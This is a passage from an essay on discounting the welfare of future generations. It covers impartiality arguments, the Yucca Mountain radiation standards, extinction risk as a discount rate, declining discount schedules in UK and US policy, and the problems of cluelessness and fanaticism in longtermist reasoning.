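These requirements conflict with impartiality. Suppose the first generation has a welfare of 100 and the next hundred generations have 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. An impartial planner shouldn't mind if we rearrange these levels so that the first generation has 0 and the rest have 1, 2 and so on up to 100. If instead the first generation has 0 and the others keep their original levels of 0 to 99, no generation's welfare differs by more than 1 from its level in the rearranged future.

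By using more generations and smaller steps, we can make the largest difference 0.001, or as small as we like. An endless future has room for runs of every length. Continuity then implies that reducing the first generation's welfare from 100 to 0 makes the future no worse, even though nobody else gains anything, which contradicts the third requirement. In a finite future, the steps can only get so small, and the small differences still add up to 100.

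If the planner gives up equal treatment, she can meet all four requirements by using weights that add up to a finite total. Any constant δ above zero gives such weights, so the argument doesn't favour a δ of 1% over a millionth of 1%. It counts against Lloyd's proposal as much as against a δ of zero, because a weight of at least 0.1 a year for ever adds up to infinity. Even the slow curve fails, because its total also grows without limit.

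We needn't give up equal treatment, however, because the future may not be endless. If humanity faces even a small, steady chance of extinction and its population doesn't grow too fast, the expected number of people who will ever live is finite. A planner can then add up their welfare with equal weights, discounting only for the chance of extinction.

She could also give up the first requirement. One way is to compare running totals and call a future better if its total eventually moves ahead and stays ahead. If only the odd-numbered generations flourish in one future and only the even-numbered ones flourish in another, the first future's total is repeatedly ahead by one generation and then level again, so the planner ranks neither above the other. It seems more reasonable to leave some comparisons unsettled than to conclude that a child born in 2326 matters less than one born today.

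The economist Graciela Chichilnisky objects that a constant discount rate creates a "dictatorship of the present". If welfare has upper and lower limits, then whenever such a rate ranks one future above another, there is some date after which nothing that happens can reverse the ranking. She proposes adding a separate term for how things go in the very long run, so that neither the present nor the distant future can settle every comparison alone.

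### Everyone alive at once

The economist John Quiggin argues that a planner who treats living people equally must also treat all generations equally. He illustrated the point in a post on Crooked Timber with a mother, her children and her grandchildren. In *Equity between overlapping generations* (2008), he proves it for a simple model in which each generation lives for two periods, first young and then old.

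His main assumption is that, within any period, increasing the total welfare of the people then alive is an improvement. He also assumes that a change is an improvement if it makes some people's whole lives better and nobody's worse, that rankings are consistent in the way described above, and that people whom a choice doesn't affect make no difference to it. He shows that a planner who accepts these assumptions must add up everyone's lifetime welfare without discounting.

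Suppose Ann is old in 2050 when Ben is young, and Ben is old in 2080 when Cat is young. A planner takes one unit of welfare from Ben in 2050 and gives it to Ann, then takes one unit from Cat in 2080 and gives it to Ben. The total in each period is unchanged, and so is the total over Ben's life. Overall, Ann gains a unit and Cat loses one. If neither transfer makes things better or worse, Cat's unit must be worth the same as Ann's, even though they never met. We can extend the chain to people born in any century.

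People's impatience about their own lives doesn't change this conclusion. Suppose everyone counts enjoyment in old age for half as much as enjoyment in youth, and a city postpones a music festival from 2050 to 2080. Ann loses half a unit, because she would have been old at the earlier festival. Ben loses a full unit in youth and gains half a unit in old age. Cat gains a full unit. The total change is zero, so the city should hold as many festivals as it can, whatever their dates. Quiggin thinks people who infer a social δ from private impatience are confusing a preference for enjoying good things while young with a preference for people born earlier.

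A reader of Crooked Timber objected that discounting doesn't actually favour the old. If people live to 75 and δ is 3%, a 25-year-old's remaining fifty years count about 1.5 times as much as a 50-year-old's remaining twenty-five. That is correct if we discount from today, as Lloyd does. Another reader replied that Quiggin was comparing whole lives, including the years already past. No decision can change those years, so the objection has some merit.

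But discounting from today conflicts with another of Quiggin's assumptions. A scheme might take 10 units of welfare from every member of one generation now, give each of them 12 units in forty years and affect nobody else. At a δ of 1%, the 12 units count for only about 8, so the planner rejects a scheme that would improve the life of everyone it affects. Lloyd could reply that his claim is about a duty to save people, and that those people may agree to wait for a benefit. Someone who builds δ into the measure of how well things go can't give that reply, and must accept that a change can be for the worse even if it improves every life it affects.

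### Two radiation limits for one mountain

Yucca Mountain in Nevada is a proposed burial site for spent nuclear fuel, and the most serious leaks might not occur for several hundred thousand years. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008) set two limits on radiation from the buried waste. For the first 10,000 years, the projected dose to someone living nearby must not exceed 15 millirem a year. From then until a million years after burial, the limit is 100 millirem a year. For comparison, the average American receives about 300 millirem a year from natural sources.

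According to the Congressional Research Service's *EPA’s Final Health and Safety Standard for Yucca Mountain*, the federal government had never tried to regulate public health so far into the future. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2009) then adopted the later limit in its rules for the site.

The agency's original 2001 limits covered only the first 10,000 years. Congress had told it to follow the findings of the National Academy of Sciences, which saw "no scientific basis" for stopping there, and in 2004 a federal court threw out the cut-off. The agency then proposed a limit of 350 millirem for the later period. Many members of the public complained that this was unsafe and unfair to future generations, and the final rule reduced the limit to 100 millirem.

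The agency also changed how it would judge the forecasts. It had planned to use the median, the middle result when a computer simulates many possible futures. If 60 of 100 simulations give a dose of 10 millirem and the other 40 give 1,000, the median is 10 but the mean is 406. The final rule uses the mean, so a site can't pass simply because most simulations turn out well.

The agency argued for the higher limit on the grounds that forecasts over hundreds of thousands of years are too uncertain to reliably distinguish between very small risks. It didn't argue that later people matter less. It also pointed out that international bodies recommend a yearly limit of 100 millirem for the public from sources other than medicine and natural radiation. The Academy had left room for this choice by saying that a single standard could apply to all generations, but that society might prefer some other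 idea of fairness between them.

An uncertain forecast can be too low as easily as too high, so uncertainty alone does not justify allowing a larger dose. The better defence is that 100 millirem is safe enough for anyone. But then the only apparent reason to give people in the first 10,000 years a stricter limit is that engineers can more easily show that they have met it.

If we read the two limits as a discount on harm, and assume harm is proportional to dose, people after the first 10,000 years have a weight of 0.15. A constant δ of about 0.019% a year would produce the same weight after 10,000 years. At 1% a year, the weight would be one divided by a number with 44 digits, and a planner would have no reason to set any limit for those people.

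The limits depend on years since burial, not on distance in time from whoever is applying them, so they avoid the changes of plan that Strotz described. But a fixed date has an odd effect on people who live through it. A girl born near the mountain ten years before the change would be protected by the 15-millirem limit until her tenth birthday, and after that the waste could legally expose her to nearly seven times as much radiation.

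## Can the chance that the future never arrives justify a discount?

An official who counts every life equally can still give less weight to protecting the people of 2326 from the waste store, because a war or pandemic might kill everyone before then.

Suppose humanity's chance of going extinct, the extinction hazard, is the same every year, and call it h. The chance of surviving one year is 1 − h, and the chance of surviving t years is (1 − h) multiplied by itself t times. For a small h, that is almost exactly

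S(t) = e^(−ht)

This is the formula for a constant δ, with h replacing δ. If h is 0.1% a year, humanity has a 74% chance of lasting until 2326, so a seal that would save 10,000 people that year saves 7,400 in expectation. A δ of 0.1% also gives 7,400, but only because each of the 10,000 people is counted as about three quarters of a person. If the official knew for certain that humanity would survive until 2326, she would go back to 10,000, but a planner with a δ of 0.1% would stay at 7,400.

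Stern's 0.1% is an extinction hazard of this kind. Taken literally, it implies a 9.5% chance that humanity dies out within a century and a 63% chance that it does so within a thousand years. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord estimates a one in six chance of existential catastrophe this century, or about 0.18% a year, though his figure includes permanent ruin as well as extinction. People who believe in temporal impartiality can disagree about these figures without giving up their view.

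### When a choice changes the odds

A government can safely treat the hazard as a fixed discount rate when choosing between a waste seal and a flood barrier, since neither affects whether humanity survives. Doing so leads to serious errors when a choice does affect humanity's survival.

If the annual risk of extinction, h, is constant, humanity can expect to last another 1/h years, which is 500 years at a risk of 0.2%. Suppose a treaty to control engineered viruses would permanently cut the risk to 0.1%. Humanity could then expect to last 1,000 years, and the expected number of future people would double if the population stayed the same size. But a planner who has fixed her discount rate at 0.2% gives future years the same weights with or without the treaty. She therefore counts both futures as 500 years, so the treaty seems to have no benefit.

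She could also make the opposite mistake of counting the hazard twice. If she works out the chance of survival under each option and then discounts at 0.2% as well, the two futures are worth 250 and 333 years. The treaty's gain shrinks from 500 years to 83. To avoid both mistakes, she has to leave the hazard out of the discount rate and work out the chance of survival separately for each option.

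Only δ then remains in the rate, and it can still make a large difference. With a δ of 1% added to the hazard, the treaty raises the value of the future from 83 present years to 91, a gain of less than eight years. A planner who justifies that 1% by citing the risk of extinction therefore leaves out nearly all the value of reducing that risk.

### The Paradox of Doom

Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that people who come to believe in a higher risk of extinction become more impatient, and so less willing to invest in avoiding it. In their model, nobody has a pure time preference. Everyone has the same yearly chance m of dying from ordinary causes, whatever their age, and humanity has a yearly chance M of going extinct.

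A selfish person discounts at roughly m + M, because she doesn't care whether she dies alone or with everyone else. The head of a family dynasty cares equally about each generation, and births make up for ordinary deaths. If the dynasty stays the same size, he therefore discounts only at M. A social planner who adds up everyone's welfare ends up with the same rate in the long run. If m is 2%, the yearly rates are approximately these:

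| Decision-maker | Extinction hazard of 0.1% | Extinction hazard of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish individual | 2.1% | 3% |
| Head of a dynasty of constant size | 0.1% | 1% |
| Social planner, constant population, long run | 0.1% | 1% |

Growiec and Prettner add a case based on Richard Dawkins's "selfish gene". A child carries only half of each parent's genes, so one birth doesn't fully make up for one death. On this view, ordinary mortality still gives some reason to discount the future.

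To the selfish person, a medicine that lowers her own chance of dying by 0.1 percentage points a year is as good as a treaty that lowers the extinction hazard by the same amount. The dynasty's head and the planner have much more reason to want the treaty, since no number of births can make up for extinction. Their discount rates are also more sensitive to the hazard. When it rises from 0.1% to 1% a year, the selfish person's rate goes up by less than half, while theirs goes up tenfold, and the weight they give a benefit fifty years away falls from 95% of its full value to 61%.

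From this, Growiec and Prettner conclude that making people acknowledge the risk may be counterproductive. They allow one exception, where people believe that a particular measure will lower the risk. This exception is very large, because prevention means lowering the risk. A higher hazard is a good reason to spend less on a railway that will take fifty years to pay for itself, but the treaty is meant to lower the hazard. The model calculates discount rates and doesn't include a choice about whether to reduce M.

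Adding that choice can reverse the conclusion. With an m of 2% and no risk of extinction, the selfish person expects to live another 50 years. An extinction hazard of 0.2% reduces this to about 45 years, and a hazard of 2% reduces it to 25. A treaty that removed the whole hazard would therefore add about five years to her life expectancy at the lower hazard and 25 at the higher one, so she should be willing to pay more for it if she thinks the danger is greater.

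The paradox does hold for measures that reduce the risk by only a fixed amount. Cutting the annual risk from 0.2% to 0.1% adds 500 years to the expected future, but cutting it from 2.1% to 2% adds only about two and a half, because the remaining risk will probably cut the future short anyway. A given reduction is therefore less valuable when the risk is high, but only because there is less future to save.

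The effect also probably doesn't explain much of what people do. Growiec and Prettner cite a meta-analysis of experiments in which adults discounted at about 33% a year on average. Another percentage point would hardly change the behavior of somebody that impatient. Their other explanation for neglect, that people dismiss dangers that have never happened, seems more likely.

### What is one safe century worth?

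The treaty in the example lowers the hazard permanently, but many real measures lower it only temporarily. Suppose a measure removed the 0.2% hazard for a hundred years, and it then returned. Humanity would certainly survive the century and then face the same expected 500 years as before, so the gain would be 100 years. If the hazard were 2%, the expected future would rise from 50 years to 150, and the gain would again be 100 years.

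The philosopher David Thorstad bases an objection to longtermism on this result in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). In his simplest model, each century that humanity survives has a value of v, and the risk of extinction in every century is r. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% a century, this comes to 4v. Removing all of this century's risk raises it to 5v, a gain of one century's value. At a risk of 1%, the same step raises it from 99v to 100v, which is the same gain. Removing half of this century's risk adds half a century's value, whatever r is.

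This is awkward for people who say that preventing extinction must come first because the risk is so high. Unless they also expect the risk to fall later, a high estimate doesn't make halving this century's risk any more valuable, and it implies that the future they want to protect is much shorter. If all dangers together amount to a constant hazard of 0.1% a year, humanity can expect another thousand years, or about 100 billion births. The asteroid system that halves a one-in-a-million risk this century then saves 50,000 of those lives in expectation, at $400,000 each. A δ of 0.1% gives the same cost per life, but here everybody's welfare counts in full.

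Longtermists reply that humanity is living through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a "time of perils". We have recently become able to destroy ourselves and haven't yet learned to control that ability, but if we get through the next century or so, the danger will be far lower. People might, for example, settle other planets, build better institutions, or use advanced AI to detect threats. If humanity survives this century, it could then last for a very long time.

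How much this helps depends on how soon and how far the risk falls. In Thorstad's model, removing a 20% risk this century has roughly the following value.

| Risk per century after this one | Value of removing this century's risk |
|---|---|
| Stays at 20% for ever | 1 century |
| Stays at 20% for ten more centuries, then falls to 1% | 3 centuries |
| Falls to 1% at once | 20 centuries |
| Stays at 20% for ten more centuries, then falls to 0.01% | 216 centuries |
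| Falls to 0.01% at once | 2,000 centuries |

A modest or delayed fall in extinction risk isn't enough to produce the enormous values that longtermists usually cite. Thorstad also doubts the reasons for expecting a sharp fall. A settlement on Mars would protect humanity from an asteroid, but it is much less clear that it would protect anyone from a hostile AI.

But a longtermist doesn't have to be confident that the risk will fall. Suppose she thinks there is one chance in two million that humanity, if it survives this century, will be safe for the next billion years. A billion years is ten million centuries, so if humanity would be safe for that long, removing a 20% risk now gains two million centuries on average. Multiplying by the one-in-two-million chance leaves an expected gain of one century, which alone doubles the value Thorstad's model assigns. To reject her conclusion, we must either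 be nearly certain that high risk will persist or refuse to let such small probabilities decide what we do. Many people would refuse, and they can do so without giving future people less weight.

### Why an uncertain rate falls with distance

The longtermist's reply works because the average of several survival chances is higher than the survival chance calculated from the average hazard. Suppose an official thinks the extinction hazard is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01% a year, and constant either way. Humanity's chance of lasting a thousand years is almost zero at 1% and 90% at 0.01%, so she should use the average of those chances, 45%. Using the average hazard of about 0.5% would instead give a chance of 0.6%. Over a thousand years, her uncertain hazard is equivalent to a known one of only 0.08% a year.

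Weitzman applied similar reasoning to interest rates in 1998. His uncertainty is about what invested money will earn over the coming centuries, and has nothing to do with whether people will exist or how much they matter. Say that money will earn either 1% a year for ever or 7% a year for ever, with even odds. At 1%, £1,000 due in a hundred years is worth £368 today, and at 7% it is worth 91p. The average is £184, which is what a single rate of 1.7% would give. In general, the effective rate over t years is

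R(t) = −(1/t) · ln(½e^(−0.01t) + ½e^(−0.07t))

| Years ahead | Effective rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6% |
| 100 | 1.7% |
| 300 | 1.2% |

The rate falls towards 1% because after a few centuries the 7% case contributes almost nothing to the average. An analyst who averaged the two rates would use 4% throughout and give a pound in 300 years about one four-thousandth of the weight that Weitzman's method gives it.

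The economist Christian Gollier showed that the same facts could seem to support the opposite advice if we ask how much a pound invested today will have grown to by the time the benefit arrives, rather than what a future pound is worth today. The 7% case then dominates the average, and the effective rate rises with time, to 6.3% at a hundred years and 6.8% at three hundred.

Gollier and Weitzman resolved the puzzle together in 2010. Both calculations had averaged pounds without adjusting for how much good a pound does in each case. If returns stay low, the economy will probably grow slowly too, and people in 2326 will be poorer than they would be with high returns, so an extra pound will help them more. With that adjustment, the two calculations give the same result, and the effective discount rate is lower for more distant dates.

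The effective rate falls only if the uncertainty lasts. If the rate were 1% or 7% at random each year, high and low years would largely cancel out, and the effective rate would stay just under 4% at every distance. Freeman and Groom (2026) tested this in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, commissioned by the UK Treasury, using British consumption data from 1830 to 2025. They found that ordinary fluctuations in growth are too small and fade too quickly to lower the rate much. Doubt about which long-run growth path the economy is on lowers it more. Many of the people they surveyed expect growth to drop from 1.5% to 1% over the next century. Allowing for such doubt, they estimate that the rate should fall by 0.75 percentage points over a hundred years and then hardly at all, a much gentler decline than in the example with 1% and 7%.

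A declining rate of this kind also avoids the problem with Lloyd's floor, under which governments reverse one another's plans merely because time has passed. If a planner in 2100 sees that investments have been earning 7% for decades, she may abandon a project her predecessors approved, but she will be acting on information they lacked.

Extending the method to δ itself is harder to justify. People eventually observe interest rates, but nothing they observe in 2100 will show which δ was correct. It is also unclear whether two moral views share a common scale of value, which averaging requires. If averaging were justified, someone who thinks that the correct δ is equally likely to be zero or 1% could average the weights, and the average would never fall below a half. The 10,000 people whom the waste seal protects would then count for about 5,200 present lives, and the government should fund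 the seal.

### What governments use

The UK has used a declining schedule of discount rates since 2003. According to HM Treasury, the rate was 3.5% for the first thirty years, 3% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% after that. Since 2018, calculations of present value have stopped at 125 years. The 10,000 people in 2326 would therefore have no weight in such a calculation, regardless of the government's view of δ.

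The 3.5% consisted of a δ of 0.5%, 2% because later people would be richer, and 1% for "catastrophic risk". Freeman and Groom explain that the 1% combined extinction with individual deaths and the chance that a project becomes obsolete, in unspecified proportions. If it were all extinction risk, humanity would have a 63% chance of dying out within a century. Individual deaths belong in the selfish person's discount rate but not in the planner's, because other people will still be there to use the railway. Freeman and Groom recommend leaving individual deaths out of the rate and accounting for obsolescence when forecasting a project's benefits.

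They would keep the 1%, but as an allowance for the fact that most public projects bring the most benefit when people are already doing well. They also recommend subtracting 0.5 percentage points for rare disasters such as deep recessions. The old catastrophe term raised the rate because a disaster that kills everyone wipes out a project's benefits. These disasters lower it because they leave people alive but poorer, which makes each pound more valuable to them. Projects that help most during these disasters, such as preparing for pandemics, would have an even lower rate.

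| UK schedule | Years 0–30 | Years 31–75 | Years 76–125 | Present value of £1 million in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the 2026 change | 3.5% | 3% | 2.5% | £51,000 |
| Recommended for standard projects | 3% | 2.5% | 2.25% | £78,000 |
| Recommended for protection against disasters | 1.5% | 1% | 0.75% | £339,000 |

In autumn 2026, the Chancellor, John Healey, confirmed a cut in the headline rate from 3.5% to 3%. University of York (2026) reports that ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and will review the rate every five years.

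Freeman and Groom regard both zero and 0.5% as plausible values of δ and recommend keeping 0.5%. The Treasury's guidance had also asked officials to test very long-term projects with a δ of zero. The review recommends that officials drop that test and instead publish the undiscounted benefits for each period, so that ministers can discuss fairness between generations separately. For projects that last longer than 125 years, including cleaning up nuclear sites, it recommends a full analysis of people's welfare instead of a standard discount rate.

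In 2003, Circular A-4, the White House's guidance on assessing regulations, told agencies to report results at discount rates of both 3%, based on returns on government debt, and 7%, based on returns on private capital. It also let agencies test a lower but still positive rate for effects on later generations. A revision in November 2023 replaced the two rates with a main rate of 2%, but in January 2025 President Trump ordered the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to withdraw it and reinstate the 2003 version. A benefit of $1 million in a hundred years is worth $138,000 today at 2%, $52,000 at 3% and about $1,150 at 7%.

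OMB (2026) sets separate discount rates for studies that compare the costs of different ways of reaching the same goal. It bases these rates on the interest the government expects to pay on its bonds. After inflation, they rise from 1.1% for three years to 2% for thirty. Neither δ nor the risk of extinction enters the calculation as a separate term.

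## What follows if we cannot predict the effects of our choices?

An official deciding whether to fund a seal for a nuclear waste store might be sure that people will live nearby in 2326, and give them the same weight as people alive today. She might still doubt that she should fund the seal, because she can't tell whether it would keep the radiation in for centuries or trap gas until the store bursts. Her uncertainty about what the seal will do has no bearing on how much the people of 2326 matter.

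Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that the seal will save 10,000 people in 2326 and a 40% chance that it will kill 8,000 who would otherwise have lived. On average it saves 2,800, so she should fund it instead of saving 1,000 people this year. A laboratory then offers to find out which it will be. With the result, she can fund the seal if it works and save the 1,000 if it doesn't. That saves 6,400 people on average, 3,600 more than funding the seal without the test. The test wouldn't change the decision of a colleague with a δ of 1%. Even if it showed that the seal works perfectly, he would count the 10,000 as only about 500 present lives and save the 1,000 anyway.

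### Reasons that depend on evidence

Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, retells the story of Johann Kühberger, a cathedral music director in Passau who said that as a boy he had rescued another boy, Adolf Hitler, from drowning in the Danube. If so, the world would probably have gone far better if he had stayed on the bank. But he couldn't have known that, and everything he did know favoured jumping in, so he had a strong evidence-relative reason to save the boy.

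Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, adds that what the evidence supports depends partly on the agent's ability to draw conclusions from it. A being with unlimited reasoning ability might deduce from the official's rock samples that the seal will crack, but the official can't, so her reason to install it is no weaker.

The strength of an evidence-relative reason therefore depends on the act and on the agent's evidence. The same official could have a weak reason to seal the store and a strong one to move the waste elsewhere, although both acts would protect the same people. Another official with better data could have a strong reason to do either.

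### When later events cancel the effect

Tarsney imagines a foundation with $1 million to give away. It could fund public health in poor countries, which would add about 10,000 years of healthy life. Or it could fund research to reduce the risk of human extinction, in the hope that humanity will still exist a thousand years from now.

Even if the research succeeds, something may later cancel its effect. A war might wipe out humanity anyway, and from then on the earlier rescue would make no difference. Or, had humanity died out, another intelligent species might have evolved and built a civilisation in its place. Only the war is part of the extinction hazard, but either event would end the benefit of the research. If such events happen at a yearly rate r, the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt). With slightly simplified notation, the expected benefit of the research is

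EV = p · ∫₀ᵀ [vₑ + vₛ · n(t)] · e^(−rt) dt

Time t starts a thousand years from now and ends at T, when the last stars burn out. The grant raises humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by p. vₑ is the value of a year of civilisation on Earth, vₛ is the value of a year of civilisation around one other star, and n(t) is the number of other stars people have settled by time t.

Tarsney picks cautious values for most of these. He supposes that humanity could raise its chance of survival by one percentage point if everyone worked on nothing else for a thousand years. A grant of $1 million buys about two trillionths of that labour, so p is one in 50 trillion. He assumes that Earth keeps supporting about as much welfare as it does now and that each new star supports 300 million people. Settlement spreads at a tenth of the speed of light, so the number of settled stars grows with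 the cube of time. The table shows how much good he expects the research to do, as a multiple of the good the public health programme would do.

| Yearly rate of cancelling events (r) | If people settle other stars | If people stay on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 0.01% | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 0.001% | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 0.0001% | 47 million | 0.01 |

If people settle other stars, the research is the better choice as long as r is below about 0.0135% a year, or one cancelling event every 7,400 years. If they stay on Earth, r has to be below one event every 83 million years. The results in the middle column change so quickly because a tenfold fall in r makes the effect last ten times as long, and by then people may have settled a thousand times as many stars.

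These thresholds depend heavily on p. Tarsney mentions another estimate, that $1 million would raise the chance of survival by one in ten million. With that figure, the research would be better even if people never left Earth and r were 5% a year.

The foundation also doesn't know which row or column of the table is right. Suppose it thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that humanity will settle other stars and, if that happens, a one in a thousand chance that r is 0.0001% or less. The chance of both is one in a million. A millionth of 47 million is 47, so the research is expected to do at least 47 times as much good as the public health programme, even if every other possibility adds almost nothing. If the foundation also allows a one in a million chance that each star will power computers running 10^25 happy simulated lives, and a one in a hundred chance of much faster settlement,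 the multiple rises to about 160 billion.

So the model favours the research, but mainly because of scenarios that nobody has data about. An anonymous reviewer told Tarsney that the chance of the simulated lives and the faster settlement might be as low as 10^−1000. Tarsney thinks that is overconfident, and he seems right, since both require only technology that looks feasible. But he accepts that his own lower limits on these probabilities are partly subjective.

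### Two acts, one date

In Tarsney's formula, r works exactly like a discount rate, but it depends on what we do, so we shouldn't add a single allowance for unpredictability to δ and apply the total to everything. Tarsney suggests that r is probably higher for reforms of institutions or values than for preventing extinction, because later people can more easily undo a reform, or achieve it themselves if we fail.

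Suppose a government could protect the 10,000 people of 2326 with either the seal or a law against drilling near the store. Each year, the seal has a 0.1% chance of becoming irrelevant. For the law the chance is 2%, because a later parliament might repeal it, or might have passed it anyway. After three centuries, the seal has a 74% chance of still making a difference, and the law about 0.25%. In expectation, the seal saves 7,400 people and the law saves 25. Using 0.1% for both would overstate the law's value by a factor of about 300, and using 2% for both would understate the seal's value by the same factor.

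A discount rate also can't represent doubt about whether an act will do good or harm. Multiplying a benefit by 0.05 makes it smaller but never turns it into a harm, and the official fears that the seal might kill people.

### When unknown effects cancel out

The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that this kind of doubt extends to almost everything we do. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves gives the example of helping an old woman across the road. That delays other people by a few seconds, and some of them will conceive a child that day. Even a tiny delay changes which sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born, who does different things and has different descendants. Within a few generations, the effects on everyone else will be far larger than the benefit to the woman.

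MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* describe Lenman's argument against consequentialism. If the right act is the one with the best actual consequences, we can hardly ever know whether anyone acts rightly. We couldn't even know whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust, because it also changed who was later born. Lenman concludes that consequentialism is false, since we obviously do know that Hitler acted wrongly.

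Greaves rejects the idea that the effects of an act fade over time or that the good and bad ones balance. The number of people whose existence depends on a trivial act grows with each generation. And if each unforeseen effect is like a random step forwards or backwards, the typical size of the total grows with the square root of the number of effects, so a hundred times as many effects leaves a total about ten times as large.

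Her own answer is that the effects cancel in expectation, though not in fact. Helping the woman could lead to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, but it is just as plausible that walking past her would. If we give the two stories equal probability, they don't affect which act has the higher expected value. The same holds for every other story of this kind, so only the benefit to the woman is left to decide between the acts.

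Lenman objects that this relies on the principle of indifference, which tells us to give equal probability to possibilities when our evidence doesn't favour any of them. The principle contradicts itself if applied without restriction. Suppose all you know is that I am about to take a book from my shelf. The chance that it is red seems to be a half if the options are "red" and "not red", but much less if you list every colour. Greaves replies that some restricted version must be right even if nobody can yet state it, since medical researchers rely on something like it whenever they draw conclusions from a trial. Elinor Mason similarly argues in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) that practical reasoning needs the principle, so giving it up would be a problem for non-consequentialists too.

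### When they do not cancel

Greaves thinks other cases are much harder. A donor to the Against Malaria Foundation, which hands out bednets, can be fairly confident of saving children's lives. But saving them also changes the size of the population, which may grow because more children survive, or shrink because parents who expect their children to survive have fewer of them. Studies differ on which effect is larger. A bigger population may strain the environment, but it may also produce more inventions. Foreign donors who pay for health care may also weaken the pressure on governments to provide it.

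Here the donor has reasons to expect both large indirect benefits and large indirect harms, and no obvious way to weigh them. They don't cancel out as the two stories about the dictator did, because the arguments that the world has too many people aren't symmetrical with the arguments that it has too few. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness.

*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) denies that we can separate the two kinds of case and argues that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes. The boundary is blurred. Helping someone across the road, for instance, might make passers-by a little kinder, in which case its unseen effects would tend in one direction. If almost every act has some such systematic effect, more of our choices resemble the donor's.

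### Refusing to settle on a number

A donor could simply make her best guess about each effect and give to the charity with the highest expected value. Mogensen calls this the naive response, because her evidence doesn't seem to support any exact probability. He suggests representing her beliefs by a set R containing every probability function that fits the evidence. She then needs a rule for choosing, and he proposes the maximality rule:

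A is better than B only if EV_P(A) > EV_P(B) for every P in R

An act is permissible unless some alternative is better than it in this sense.

For example, $1 million spent on bednets at $4,000 a life saves 250 children. With an expected 10^14 future people, changing the risk of extinction by one in 100 billion would change the expected number of future lives by 1,000. If the donor's evidence allows that bednets could raise or lower the risk by that much, the expected total could be anything from 750 lives lost to 1,250 saved. Mogensen compares funding bednets with funding Make-A-Wish, which grants wishes to critically ill children at an average cost of about $7,500 each. On some of the probability functions in the donor's set, the wishes will do more good in expectation, so a donor who cares only about doing the most good needn't prefer the bednets.

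He admits that he can't prove her probabilities must be so spread out, and relies on the intuition that they should be. He is inclined to believe that bednets are the better choice, but he can't find a plausible decision theory that supports this without playing down how little we know.

The maximality rule does have a serious fault, which Mogensen shows with an argument borrowed from the philosopher Adam Elga. You know that someone will offer you two bets in turn. The first pays $15 if it rains tomorrow and costs you $10 if it doesn't. The second pays $15 if it stays dry and costs you $10 if it rains. Accepting both guarantees a profit of $5. But if your probability of rain ranges from 10% to 90%, the rule lets you turn down each bet separately and end up with nothing.

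A donor can sometimes avoid the same mistake by considering her gifts together. If her main worry about bednets is population growth, she might also fund family planning. If the two effects on population roughly cancel out, she will still have saved the children. This works only for effects she has thought of, and family planning may also have effects she hasn't foreseen.

Greaves herself allows that the sceptic may be right and that a rational person should settle on exact probabilities, however uncomfortable that feels. Lewis (2023) defends a similar position in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*. A credence is fragile if more evidence or thought would probably change it a lot. A donor with fragile estimates has good reason to keep investigating, but in the meantime they are still her best estimates.

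Lewis's view explains why more research helps, but it doesn't make the donor's number any less arbitrary. If one estimate is that bednets reduce the risk of extinction by one in 100 billion and another is that they raise it by the same amount, where she gives her money depends on which estimate she uses. She couldn't realistically observe anything that would show which is closer to the truth.

Longtermists can also reply that such judgements are only partly arbitrary. Greaves and MacAskill consider this reply in the version of their paper in the collection *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). Someone might have no idea whether a programme to track asteroids cuts the risk of an impact by a tenth or a half, and still be confident that it doesn't increase the risk. Then the programme could be worthwhile according to every probability function in her set.

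### Does cluelessness favour the near term?

Near-term projects also have unpredictable long-run effects, which weakens the common argument that we should help people now because we can't foresee the distant future. A donor may be clueless about the long-run effects of bednets, for example. If those effects count in full, they can outweigh the 250 children, because unpredictable effects can still be large.

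Projects aimed at the far future also face this problem. Mogensen doubts that they would do better under the maximality rule, because nobody can observe whether they achieve their aims, and people's intuitive guesses have a poor record where they can be checked. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids might also let somebody steer one towards the Earth. Still, cluelessness needn't affect every project equally. A donor may have a better idea of how a programme that only tracks asteroids will reduce the risk of extinction than of how bednets will change it.

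A positive δ would remove much of the difficulty. At 1% a year, everyone born after the first century counts for fewer than four billion present lives in total, so a change of one in 100 billion in the risk of extinction counts for less than a twentieth of one life. The bednets' long-run effect on extinction would then matter very little compared with the 250 children. But making our choices easier is an odd reason to decide that distant people matter less. Discounting also wouldn't help with effects on population or politics, which could be very harmful within thirty years.

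A donor might instead ignore whatever she is clueless about and act on the rest. She knows that bednets save children but doesn't know whether they help or harm people in 2326, so she buys the bednets. This lets her favour the near term without claiming that anyone counts for less. This approach seems reasonable if she has looked for evidence about the later effects and found none that favours either side, but she might use it as an excuse not to look. If the bednets do more harm than good overall, leaving the people of 2326 out of her calculation doesn't reduce the harm to them.

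### Tiny chances of vast benefits

Someone who accepts exact probabilities and expected values faces a different problem, because their decisions may depend on tiny probabilities. With Tarsney's cautious figures, the foundation's grant has a one in 50 trillion chance of affecting whether humanity survives, and most of its expected value may depend on several further unlikely assumptions. He calls such choices Pascalian, after Blaise Pascal's argument for betting on God's existence, and calls the willingness to make them fanaticism.

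He suggests a rough test for spotting them. We list each option's possible outcomes from worst to best, remove the same small probability from both ends, and compare what remains. If removing very little changes which option is best, the choice depends on extreme possibilities. With some plausible figures, the case for the research may rest on a combined probability of 10^−18 or less. With more optimistic figures, the public health programme becomes the better choice only if we ignore chances of about one in 100 million.

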